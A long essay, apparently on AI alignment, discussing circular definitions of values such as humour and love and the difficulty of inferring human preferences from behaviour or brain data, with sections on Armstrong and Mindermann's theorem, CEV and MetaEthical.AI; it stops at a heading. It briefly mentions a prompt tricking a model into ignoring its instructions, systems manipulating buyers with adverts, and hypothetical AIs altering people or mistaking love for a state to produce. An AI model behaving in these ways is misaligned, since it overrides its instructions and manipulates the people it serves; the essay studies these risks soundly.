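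The circularity objection may be correct about humour. In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1988) considers describing amusement as an inclination to laugh, but rejects this because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. Describing it as pleasure is too broad, since a warm bath also gives pleasure. Pleasure in something out of place comes closer, but a detective may enjoy finding the one clue that doesn't fit without being amused. McDowell suggests that we may be able to identify the response only by calling it amusement, and to understand amusement only as finding something comic. He doesn't commit himself to this, but asks what would follow if it were true.

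McDowell contrasts amusement with disgust. People can recognise nausea without believing in any property of disgustingness. They also have a propensity to laugh before they have any idea of the comic, but they must learn to tell amused laughter from other kinds. McDowell suggests that learning this is the same thing as coming to find some things comic.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think there is a way out of the circle. Their theory, developed in a series of papers and then in the book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), aims to explain human values such as the funny, the shameful and the enviable. They hold that emotions such as fear and amusement are natural psychological kinds, which a scientist could recognise by how they feel and what they move people to do, before deciding what deserves them. Babies laugh at peekaboo long before they could judge anything comic, which is some evidence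 for this view. McDowell could answer that a baby's delight isn't yet amusement. The dispute is partly empirical, and a learner with good brain data might do more to settle it than philosophers have.

### Neither parents nor children

McDowell is arguing against Simon Blackburn, a projectivist, who thinks that people spread their own reactions onto a world that contains nothing good or funny in itself. Blackburn offers a choice between taking the moral features of things to be the parents of our sentiments, as a realist does, and taking them to be the children, as a follower of David Hume does. McDowell replies that the features and the sentiments could be siblings. A projectivist about the comic has to say which reaction people project, and can't do so if the reaction already contains the concept of the comic. Blackburn had said it would be no surprise if the best words for the reaction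 were the ones people apply to the world. McDowell grants that these may be the most natural words, but he thinks projectivism needs another description to be available.

He credits the idea to David Wiggins, who had called psychological states and their objects "equal and reciprocal partners". In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins applies it to humour. He argues that nobody could learn what amusement is by introspection alone, without considering the things that amuse people, or say what is funny without mentioning laughter or amusement. He doesn't count the circle as an objection as long as the definition is true, because the definition is meant to show how the concept works among people who already have it.

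Wiggins also explains how a concept and a response could have developed together. People begin with a few things that make nearly everyone laugh. They class these together, disagree about new cases, and point out features to each other, such as a pause or a pompous phrase. As they notice more, they laugh at different things, and their idea of the funny changes too.

"Merits" is the most informative word in the definition. In "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), McDowell compares values with colours but says they differ in that values merit a response. A ripe tomato merely causes people to see it as red, whereas a dangerous animal merits fear, so someone who strokes it calmly may be making a mistake. Likewise, an audience can miss a good joke or laugh at a feeble one. A learner that took "funny" to mean "makes people laugh" would have to count nitrous oxide as funny, because it causes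 laughter.

If audiences can be wrong, some senses of humour may be better than others. McDowell thinks people could rank them by using their own sense of humour to work out what is really funny. He accepts that there might not be much of a ranking to find, and that people whose sense of humour was ranked as blunt would suspect a fraud. The theorist would have to take care that they weren't right.

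### From "merits" to "would cause"

An engineer would prefer a definition without the word "merits", because a learner can predict what would cause amusement but has no way to detect what deserves it. The three papers in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) explain values by how people would respond under suitable conditions.

David Lewis gives the simplest version, in which values are exactly the things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. He says that to value something is to want to want it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Neither answer mentions value, so his definition avoids the circle, but it makes values depend on what people happen to be like. If we had been disposed to want to want other things, those would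 have been values, and if we differ enough among ourselves, there may be nothing that is a value for all of us.

Applied to humour, Lewis's approach would make a remark funny if and only if it would amuse us under ideal conditions. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley 2007) discusses Elijah Millgram's objection that a joke stops making people laugh once they have heard it too often. The joke is presumably as funny as it ever was. So the ideal hearer must be new to it, and also awake, sober, fluent in the language and not going through a divorce. Pettit points out that such conditions need an independent description and can't simply be whichever ones guarantee the right response. Someone who excludes the divorce because it stops people from finding funny things funny is relying on the concept that the definition was supposed to explain.

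Pettit also describes a way to choose the conditions without relying on the concept being defined. People who use the word "red" intend to talk about the same property, so when they disagree, they look for a reason to discount someone's judgment, such as bad light. They are right to discount it if doing so helps them settle on a property that is really there. A learner that watched people do the same with jokes might find, for example, that they withdraw "not funny" when they learn that they misheard the punchline, but not when they learn that the comedian was badly paid.

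In his paper, Michael Smith proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by certain principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, relieving it is desirable, at least other things being equal. The principle contains the word "desirable", so the definition still relies on value, now within the conditions on deliberation. Lewis objected in the same symposium that it doesn't help to classify the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith disagrees, and accepts a different consequence from Lewis, which is that if no such principles are valid, then strictly speaking no act is right unless people revise what they mean by the word. In later work Smith asks instead what a person would want if "fully rational", but value is still part of that condition.

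Johnston accepts the circle more openly. For him, something is a value when substantive reason is on the side of valuing it, and he doesn't try to explain substantive reason in value-free terms. The drawback is that only someone who can already recognise a reason could apply his definition.

Smith might not apply his conditions to jokes. He contrasts moral disputes with a dispute about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter, which people are much happier to put down to taste. If humour is also a matter of taste, a learner could predict what would amuse each person and stop there. But people sometimes decide that jokes they used to laugh at were feeble, and they seem to think they have corrected a mistake.

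### Is it funny because we laugh?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether a remark is funny because we laugh, or we laugh because it is funny.

Crispin Wright turned the question into a test for qualities in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, a quality passes if the judgements of a suitable subject determine which objects have it. Under a Lewis-style definition, "funny" passes, because our disposition to laugh at a remark makes it funny. But people also explain an audience's laughter by saying that the joke was funny. Pettit reports that Johnston had the same worry about colour. If being red just is being disposed to look red, it is hard to see how a thing's redness could cause it to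 look red. The explanation would be like that of the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power.

Pettit's preferred theory lets both answers be true. "Red" may refer to an ordinary physical property of surfaces, and it refers to that property because the property produces the appearances speakers rely on. "Funny" could then refer to some feature of remarks that amuses people and explains their laughter. The traditional candidate is incongruity. Steinert argues that amusement can't present its object as incongruous, because incongruity isn't an evaluative property. Some incongruous things, such as a misfiled tax return, also aren't very funny. On Pettit's theory the feature doesn't have to be evaluative, but it would be a problem if funny remarks had nothing in common except that people find them funny.

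The order of explanation also matters if an AI can change people. If things are funny simply because people laugh at them, the AI could make traffic lights funny by altering everyone to laugh at them. A rigid definition, which refers to people as they actually are now, rules this out, as a fixed pointer does. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, thinks McDowell's comparison of values with colour faces a dilemma. On one reading it vindicates realism about values but fails to answer J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be too strange to exist, while on the other it answers Mackie but puts the realism in doubt.

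### A cruel joke at a funeral

At a funeral, a mourner whispers a cruel and very accurate impression of the widow. The woman beside him bites her lip because the impression is funny, but it would be wrong to laugh. If "merits amusement" means that amusement would be morally acceptable, then the impression doesn't merit it, and the definition wrongly implies that the impression isn't funny.

D'Arms and Jacobson named this mistake the moralistic fallacy in 2000. As Yao explains, they distinguished whether an emotion is morally proper from whether it is fitting, meaning that it represents its object accurately, and warned philosophers not to infer one from the other. In one of their examples, a rich and generous friend will stop being generous if he suspects you envy him. That gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't affect whether his possessions are enviable. Similarly, the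 widow's feelings are an excellent reason not to be amused, but they have no bearing on whether the impression is funny. McDowell had also remarked that humour in bad taste may still be extremely funny.

Distinguishing the right kind of reasons from the wrong kind lets the definition handle the cruel joke, but also makes it more circular. To apply the definition, someone now has to know which reasons for or against amusement are the right kind, and the quickest way to specify them is as the reasons that bear on whether the thing is funny.

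Some philosophers think morality can affect how funny a joke is. In *Just Joking*, Gaut (1998) describes a moralist for whom the racist and sexist jokes that earlier generations found hilarious are not funny at all. *Beyond a Joke* defends a version of moralism with the psychological claim that people can be amused only by something they appraise as benign. Sharadin holds that a moral flaw can make a joke less funny or more so, and Shoemaker holds that what is funny can also affect how people ought morally to respond. An argument from psychology need not commit the moralistic fallacy, because it concerns when amusement occurs, not whether it is decent. But it doesn't easily explain the woman at the funeral, who is amused although she knows the impression is cruel. Perhaps for a moment she doesn't take it seriously.

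A learner could make the mistake by believing what people tell it. People often say "That's not funny" as a rebuke, because a joke was funny and others were laughing. If the learner treats the phrase as a report about humour, it will conclude that cruelty always spoils a joke. If it treats the woman's stifled laugh as approval, it may arrange more impressions at funerals. It needs to record what people find funny separately from what they think it is right to find funny.

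### What love is directed at

The parallel definition of love would be that a person is lovable if and only if she merits love. This works less well, because parents love their own child, but other people aren't making a mistake if they don't love her. Smith discusses a similar case from Philippa Foot, about the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. If asked why they cared about Leningrad and not Berlin, they could only have said that they grew up in Leningrad, and a Berliner who loved Berlin would not have been wrong. Smith thinks liberty and justice are different, since people want to know whether these merit their devotion and look for reasons that would convince any rational creature. Love of a particular person seems closer to love of Leningrad.

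Philosophers disagree about which comes first, love or the value of the person loved. For Harry Frankfurt, love comes first. A daughter has special value for her father because he loves her, and his love isn't based on judging her more valuable than other children. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* describes Frankfurt's view as one of robust concern, on which to love someone is to take on her interests as your own. David Velleman takes love to be an optional response to a value that every person already has, and respect to be the least that this value requires of us. Niko Kolodny, in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), argues that the relationship is the reason for love, so the father's reason is that she is his daughter. This explains why strangers need not love her, and why he wouldn't accept a more gifted replacement.

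None of these theories makes the father's own feeling the thing that matters to him. A learner could easily get this wrong, because people use "love" for several things that matter in different ways.

| What "love" refers to | Example | What a learner should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A state to be produced | A warm feeling that a drug could cause | Bring it about, if people want it |
| An attitude that makes its object matter | A mother's concern for her daughter | Look after the daughter |
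| A standard for judging lives | The verdict that a rich man who died friendless missed something | Count the lack of love against a life |

Suppose the daughter needs an expensive operation. For the same money, an AI could buy a drug that makes her mother's love more intense but does nothing for the girl. The AI has learned, correctly, that the mother's love is the most important thing in her life. If it treats that love as a state to produce, it will buy the drug. If the girl then dies, it may find the mother another child to love just as intensely. The mother would be horrified, because the girl herself mattered to her. The AI would have correctly identified love in the mother's brain but ignored whom that love was for.

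Using love as a standard for judging lives can lead to a similar error. An AI might try to make everyone love someone, but a pill that made the friendless man love an acquaintance would hardly have improved his life.

### An instruction to love humanity

Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity, and letting its understanding of love deepen as it grows more intelligent. The AI itself is supposed to love people, so the goal gives it no reason to fill them with loving feelings. By love he means compassion and the companionate love of friends and family, not romantic love or attachment to a particular individual. Across many psychological studies, people consistently name trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. In another study, people found it very contradictory to say that one person loved another without being invested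 in her well-being for her own sake.

Prinzing thinks this would be much easier than CEV. The AI could use real loving relationships as fallible examples, whereas nobody has an example of an extrapolated volition. The AI would love everyone equally, so one person's hatred of another would give it no reason to do harm. He argues that if you love two friends and one wants the other destitute, your love for the second undercuts your reason to grant the first friend's wish.

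Prinzing's proposal does not answer the question of meaning, because he assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of teaching an AI such concepts. His evidence about love also consists of what people judge love to be. Those judgments are a legitimate source of examples, but relying on them puts his AI in the same position as CEV's learner, which also has to get its concept of love from people.

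Prinzing also moves much of the difficulty from love to well-being. He considers a religious zealot who sincerely believes that forcing people to convert is good for them, and replies that the zealot has false beliefs about well-being and that a superintelligence would have better ones. He adds that people mostly agree about which things are good for a person, even when they disagree about why. That may be true of health and friendship, but the zealot and his victims disagree about conversion. The AI would have to decide whose beliefs about well-being to trust, and CEV makes such decisions through idealisation, which Prinzing hoped to do without.

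Giving an AI the goal of loving people creates another problem, because the goal is about the AI's own attitude. In the same way, a man whose main aim is to be a loving husband has an aim about himself. Prinzing could answer that the AI can reach this goal only by coming to care about people for their own sakes. If it did, it would no longer need the original goal and could discard it, as CEV allows for its initial dynamic. If it did not, it would be treating love as a state to produce, this time in itself.

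### A learner that never laughs

Replacing the words in the circular definition of "funny" with invented ones shows what the definition offers a system with no sense of humour. A thing is glimmish if and only if it merits glimming, and to glim at a thing is to find it glimmish. This could describe the funny and amusement, but it could equally describe the embarrassing and embarrassment, or a pair no human has ever thought of. A learner that starts with nothing else cannot tell which pair is meant, so for that learner the circle is vicious.

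The circular definition lacks a base case. People who laugh get one from their own amusement, and can use the definition to see how their amusement relates to what deserves it. A learner has to get one from examples that people have sorted. Once it has those examples, the definition becomes informative, because it implies that a laugh can be mistaken and that the learner should look for what justifies a laugh as well as what causes it.

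People leave little evidence of their reasons for finding things funny. McDowell remarks that argument is not an important part of humour, and that trying to persuade someone that a thing is funny is typically self-defeating. A learner can read a great deal of argument about justice, but people seldom explain at length why one pause is funnier than another. The learner might find out more about humour from a comedian's successive drafts than from a philosopher's definition.

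Some philosophers would say that the AI still wouldn't know what funniness is. In later work, Johnston argues that anyone who has never been moved by the ways things are charming, banal or sublime is ignorant of those values. McDowell, replying to López de Sa, calls it a crazy idea that values must affect the desires of someone who is blind to them. An AI might therefore know everything about jokes and not care for them at all.

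CEV can work without such an interest in jokes, because the learner has to predict what people would want but doesn't have to share their enjoyment. A colour-blind electrician can sort red wires from green ones with a meter. But someone with normal colour vision had to calibrate the meter, and it can be trusted only for the kinds of wire they tested it on. If a joke were unlike any that people have judged, the learner would have to work out how they would respond, and it couldn't get the answer from the definition of "funny".

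## Recovering values from a brain

At an office party, a comedian tells two jokes. Nora, an employee, laughs at joke A and keeps a straight face through joke B. Even with an exact definition of "funny", a learner can't tell for certain from her laugh alone whether joke A amused her. She may have laughed because the comedian is her cousin. She may also have loved joke B but kept a straight face because her manager was standing beside her.

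People constantly make guesses like these and often agree about them. Applied to recovering values, the circularity objection is that a learner can make such guesses only if someone has already specified which brain states are values. A theorem supports this version of the objection.

The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. These programs usually assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random slips. But people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, and many of their mistakes follow regular patterns. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a program can infer about people if it doesn't know how rational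 they are.

### Three explanations of one laugh

In their model, behaviour comes from a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person's policy π when p(R) = π. The learner observes π and needs to find R.

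Nora's policy at the party is to laugh at A and stay silent at B. (Treating a laugh as a choice is a simplification, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) At least three explanations fit this policy.

| Planner | Reward at joke A | Reward at joke B | What Nora wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Laugh 1, silence 0 | Laugh 0, silence 1 | Exactly what she does |
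| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule and ignores reward | Laugh 0, silence 0 | Laugh 0, silence 0 | Nothing |
| Contrary: takes the action with the lowest reward | Laugh −1, silence 0 | Laugh 0, silence −1 | The opposite of what she does |

An AI trying to please Nora would act differently in each case. If she is rational, it would let her keep reacting as she does. If she is indifferent, nothing it did could please or displease her. If she is contrary, it would get her to keep a straight face during joke A and laugh at joke B.

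Nobody who knows Nora would choose any of these explanations. A colleague would probably say that both jokes amused her and that she stifled one laugh because of her manager. This explanation also combines a reward function with a planner, but so does a rival explanation in which she cares more about her manager's opinion than about laughing and made no mistake.

Watching Nora for longer doesn't settle which explanation is right. Suppose she hears joke B again at home and laughs. A perfectly rational Nora might want to be silent at work and laugh at home, and a contrary Nora might want the reverse, so the laugh doesn't confirm her colleague's explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and the explanations still fit equally well.

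### What the theorem establishes

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, namely the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling all of Nora's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of her options unchanged. But if the learner doesn't know how rational she is, the candidate reward functions include both a function and its negative.

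A wrong guess about a person's reward function can lead an AI to choose a bad plan. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best available plan, measured by the person's true reward function. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst outcomes, and say the gap is 10. A plan that falls 3 short of the best outcome is 7 above the worst. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst outcome becomes the best, and the same plan now falls 7 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

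Scientists face a similar ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data can distinguish the two, but it makes no practical difference which one physicists use. With preferences, the choice matters, because an AI that acts on Nora's supposed wishes will do opposite things depending on which explanation it accepts.

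### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Occam's razor is the common rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't eliminate the hypothesis of the contrary Nora, even though it looks needlessly complicated.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs something. In the simplest pair that fits Nora's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any explanation in the table. For the indifferent Nora, the program returns the policy as the planner and sets every reward to zero. For the rational Nora, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to pick the highest reward. For the contrary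 Nora, it also negates both the planner and the reward function. All three explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

Adding two minus signs also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite. Suppose Nora's colleague has found the right pair (p, R). The pair (−p, −R) fits just as well, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. This second pair is about as simple as the first, but it implies that Nora hates everything her colleague thinks she likes.

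The result depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others take pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short, and they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ slightly in length, and those differences could matter. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable, but nothing ensures that the true explanation is the shorter one.

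In the NeurIPS 2018 version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. They argue for this from human psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a buyer must separate this effect from what she really wants, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear a new argument. Any particular account of a person's mistakes therefore contains information that isn't in her behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is as simple as the others, simplicity gives little reason to choose it over them.

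Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the odd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three in the table, but it allows hybrids, such as one in which Nora is an automaton about puns and a perfect maximiser about everything else.

### Where the missing assumption comes from

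The learner needs an assumption, which observation alone can't supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they point out that their theorem applies to people too. Nora's colleagues see only her behaviour, yet they largely agree about what she wanted, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn by observing.

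The learner needs a normative assumption before it can find human values in the evidence. The assumptions that people use to understand each other are in human brains, but the learner would already need a normative assumption to recognise them there, which makes the process circular.

The circle is vicious for a learner that starts with no assumptions, because every reward function passes, just as every number satisfies x = x. Programmers can fix this by writing in an assumption by hand, which acts like the base case in the factorial program. They could write that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want, which rules out the contrary Nora. They could add that people's reactions in relaxed company are better evidence than their reactions beside a manager, which supports her colleague's explanation. Programmers can accept both assumptions without knowing what Nora finds funny,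 whereas writing in "joke B is funny" would give the learner the answer it is supposed to find.

The line between the two kinds of input isn't sharp. If the programmers tell the learner to disregard whatever people do when drunk, some of Nora's friends might object that she is most herself after two glasses of wine. Their disagreement with the programmers would be partly about how she should live. The choice of assumption can also decide whether something counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. If we assume instead that the adverts overrode what buyers wanted, the same purchases count as harm, and the sales figures fit both readings.

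The objection is therefore right that human judgement enters before the learning begins. It is also right that observing more behaviour won't correct a bad assumption, because the learner can predict behaviour perfectly even when the assumption is wrong. But a few general assumptions could still let the learner discover what Nora thinks of thousands of jokes that the programmers have never heard.

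Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem with David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply any conclusion about what ought to be. The comparison may make the problem look worse than it is. What Nora ought to want doesn't follow from how she behaves, but what she does want seems to be a fact about her, and the facts about her include more than her behaviour. CEV would also give the learner a model of her brain.

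### Looking inside the head

An appendix to the paper uses a poker game to test how much this would help. Alice holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, almost certainly doesn't have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would win, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing heavily, and have judged from his confidence that he would win. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

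Her action fits both explanations, but her reasoning could show which is correct. If she is after money, her brain runs a procedure that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she is after Bob, the procedure estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. Anyone who could read the procedure could tell which she was after, but only if the variable that seems to represent Bob's behaviour really does. Neurons aren't labelled the way a program's variables can be, so the learner also has to work out what they represent. This difficulty is related to the pointers problem.

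Armstrong, who did this work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later designed a procedure that starts from such internal states. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI would do most of the inference while people supplied the right assumptions. The basic unit is a partial preference, which is a comparison, within a person's mental model, between two versions of a situation that differ in one respect. When Nora wishes her manager weren't standing there, she is comparing the party with him to the same party without him.

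The learner would work out what the parts of her mental model stand for by checking which brain states predict which things in the outside world. A state that comes and goes with the manager probably represents him. The state has to be fairly simple, since some contrived combination of neurons will match almost anything. The learner would also group similar partial preferences, extend them to new cases and add them up, giving more weight to the stronger ones. It would also use preferences about preferences. If a man is afraid of flying but wishes he weren't, the wish reduces the weight of the fear.

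Armstrong acknowledges that counting these states as preferences is a normative assumption, and that nothing in the universe compels anyone to make it. He thinks some such theory is necessary because the usual shortcuts for inferring preferences agree only in ordinary life, where people mostly do what they say they want and regret what goes against it. But in 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games, and nobody expects complete honesty about values in a political debate. People can usually see when a shortcut has failed, but the learner would need that judgement written down. An AI might also move people into conditions so unusual that the shortcuts all led to different conclusions.

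He also restricts the evidence to short, ordinary questions, because long questioning can create new preferences. This departs from CEV, which deliberately considers people under very unusual conditions.

One reader objected that once the programmers have chosen a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check it against. Armstrong largely accepts this, and speaks of synthesising a person's preferences rather than learning them. Different reasonable procedures would then give Nora somewhat different values, and he hopes only that all of them would be acceptable. He estimated that the approach had a better than 10 per cent chance of being possible. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an agent that has contradictory preferences but is far simpler than a human brain.

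### Charity and innate drives

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI tries to specify the whole inference mathematically. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. This leaves the philosophical problem of which beliefs and values to attribute to a brain. The AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, so that running the brain forward and running the algorithm forward give corresponding results. The algorithm should also compress the person's behaviour well and be charitable. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes the aim as finding explanations that are coherent and instrumentally rational, in the sense that the person takes suitable means to her ends.

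These conditions do better than simplicity alone. The contrary Nora is about as uncharitable as an explanation can be. The indifferent Nora probably fails the causal condition, because a real brain seems to weigh options before it acts, and a fixed rule has no such step.

The normative assumption here is charity, which comes from how people interpret each other. Too much charity would treat mistakes as wishes. For example, it would imply that a buyer who pays more for chocolate because of her social security number wants to pay according to her number. The other conditions might prevent this, depending on how much weight each one gets.

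Ku also wants more than the values a brain has now, so the proposal already involves a form of idealisation. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one it would arrive at by making better decisions without unrelated distortions of value. When a reader asked how anyone could measure a distortion, the answer was that the decisions in question are about what to value or how to decide, and that a person's higher-order utility determines which are best.

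Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, and that the rest of the brain learns what to pursue from their signals. On this view, Nora was born with drives towards things like play and other people's approval, and she learned her taste in comedians. A learner could use knowledge of the drives to rule out many strange explanations of her laugh. But this machinery produces both a smoker's craving for nicotine and a father's love for his daughter, so the learner would still need a way to tell which desires count as values.

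All four approaches need some human judgement, though none of them asks the programmers for a list of values.

| Approach | Assumption it adds | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the brain's procedures | Internal states represent what they seem to represent | Correlations between brain and world, and a judgement about which ones matter |
| Armstrong's partial preferences | Comparisons in a person's mental models are preferences | Armstrong's view of what a preference is |
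| Ku's MetaEthical.AI | The best interpretation makes a person coherent and rational | The way people interpret each other |
| Byrnes's innate drives | Values grow out of what the brain's reward signals teach | Neuroscience, and a decision about which learned desires count |

### Bias or preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann take people's agreement about each other's mistakes as a sign of shared assumptions. Phil Goetz, who made the early charge about justification, also doubts that the right assumptions exist. He thinks people have no consistent rule for telling a bias from a preference, so a learner can't copy one.

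Goetz tells an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing. His students decided to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. The professor may have had a bias towards the left side of the room or a preference for attentive students. Perhaps it was a preference that became a bias when he kept the habit with his next class. Goetz doesn't think there is a right answer.

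His other examples are about evolution. People evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to children, but few would say that a couple using contraception are making a mistake. This suggests that what matters is what the person wants, not what the desire evolved to achieve. By the same rule, the taste for fat, sugar and salt would be a human value to preserve. One commenter accepted this, but pointed out that people also want to be healthy, which can outweigh the taste. The reply works for food because it treats the case as a conflict between two preferences, so nobody has to decide whether the taste is a bias. The learner must still find out how much each preference matters.

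Goetz also argues that more cases wouldn't help, because resolving one ambiguity gives no information about another. A learner who knew that the professor's habit was a bias, for instance, still wouldn't know how to classify a taste for salt. He concludes that giving human values to an AI is a badly posed problem with no complete solution, and that the only consistent way to produce something with human values is to produce more humans.

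That conclusion is stronger than his examples support. If somebody had told the professor about the experiment, he could have said whether he wanted to go on lecturing from the corner. His answer would be evidence of his values, assuming that people's informed judgments of their own habits bear on what they value. Goetz himself accepts that a learner would have some information about how to extend human values. He thinks more value systems fit the evidence as the AI and its surroundings become less like a human and a human environment. CEV can tolerate some of this ambiguity because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. But a powerful AI would create many unfamiliar situations, where Goetz expects the evidence to run out.

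Even complete knowledge of Nora's preferences might leave something out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A learner might record that Nora ranks joke A above joke B without recording that she found B cruel. This is a more serious problem for Armstrong, who wants a single utility function, than for CEV. CEV needs to predict what people would want done, and it could use a model of Nora's reasons as well as her rankings.

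### A learner needs a goal before it finds any

In 2005 Hibbard asked which values would drive a CEV superintelligence while it was maturing. CEV doesn't specify them, and relies on the mature system to discover what humanity wants. Hibbard thought that intelligence would need reinforcement learning, as brains and evolution do, and reinforcement learning needs something to reward from the beginning. According to Hibbard, the Singularity Institute answered that its system would be an optimisation process without a mind and wouldn't need such values. He replied that intelligence without reinforcement learning would be much less efficient, and perhaps physically impossible.

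Language models have since weakened his argument. A language model acquires most of its knowledge by being trained to predict the next piece of human text with less error. Low prediction error is a goal in Hibbard's sense, but developers didn't have to recover it from a brain. Human values do enter later, when developers use reinforcement learning to shape the model's behavior, often with people's ratings as the reward. Hibbard was right that a learner needs an initial goal, but that goal can differ from the ones it is meant to find.

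Hibbard also noticed an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's treatment of emotion recognition. Yudkowsky had used his story about tiny smiley faces to mock plans that depend on recognising human happiness, yet the 2004 essay describes a system that recognises human screams. Hibbard asked why one system could recognise emotion when others couldn't.

### What a language model knows about jokes

Joel Leibo and colleagues think language models have removed part of the difficulty. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* discusses a puzzle from 2016 about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers thought it would be hard to write a reward function that included this common sense. Language models already encode the fact that a wrapper is less likely than a phone to belong to someone, and a user can tell the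 model to behave as a human janitor would.

The same knowledge would help with Nora. Human writing is full of remarks such as "she was only being polite", and a model trained on it can produce her colleague's explanation without anyone writing a rule about managers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because such remarks are more human behaviour to the learner, and predicting that people will make them is different from accepting them as true. Programmers who ask the model what Nora wanted and act on its answer are themselves supplying the reasonable normative assumption that people usually explain each other correctly.

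This also limits what tests of a model's sense of humour can show. A model that could reliably predict which of two jokes an audience will laugh at more would have learned a great deal about the audience's policy, but the theorem applies even to a learner that knows the policy perfectly. A better test for recovery would ask the model why Nora stayed silent at joke B and compare its answer with her friends' answers. A model that did well would have learned the assumptions people use to explain each other, but not whether those assumptions are correct.

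Leibo and colleagues doubt that people share a hidden common goal, and argue that societies work without one because they have ways to settle conflicts. They think what is appropriate depends on the setting and is often arbitrary, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service one. If they are right, we shouldn't expect a learner to find one correct answer about how funny an office party ought to be, though it could still learn that joke B amused Nora.

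A model can learn all this about Nora and not act on it. Leibo and colleagues observe that when language models fail, they often seem to forget which role they are meant to play, for example when a user's prompt tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. The model presumably still has the information about what a janitor would do with a phone, but that information no longer guides its behaviour. CEV's builders therefore also need an AI that reliably acts on what the learner finds.

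## Who decides what counts as wiser

Suppose the learner finds out that joke B struck Nora as both funny and cruel. The next question for CEV is whether she would still laugh if she were wiser. One friend thinks a wiser Nora would be kinder and would wince. Another thinks she would be harder to offend and would laugh. The friends agree about what Nora is like now but disagree about what would make her wiser, so the learner can't choose between them without its own standard of wisdom.

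The standard for what counts as wiser has to come from people. The circularity objection to idealisation is that the learner can't work out what a wiser person would be like without first having a wiser person's verdict on what wisdom is. Yudkowsky answered this in 2004 by ordering the questions so that no answer depends on itself. This lets the procedure start, but it doesn't guarantee that it will settle, or that it would reach the same result from a different starting point.

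### Flongier people

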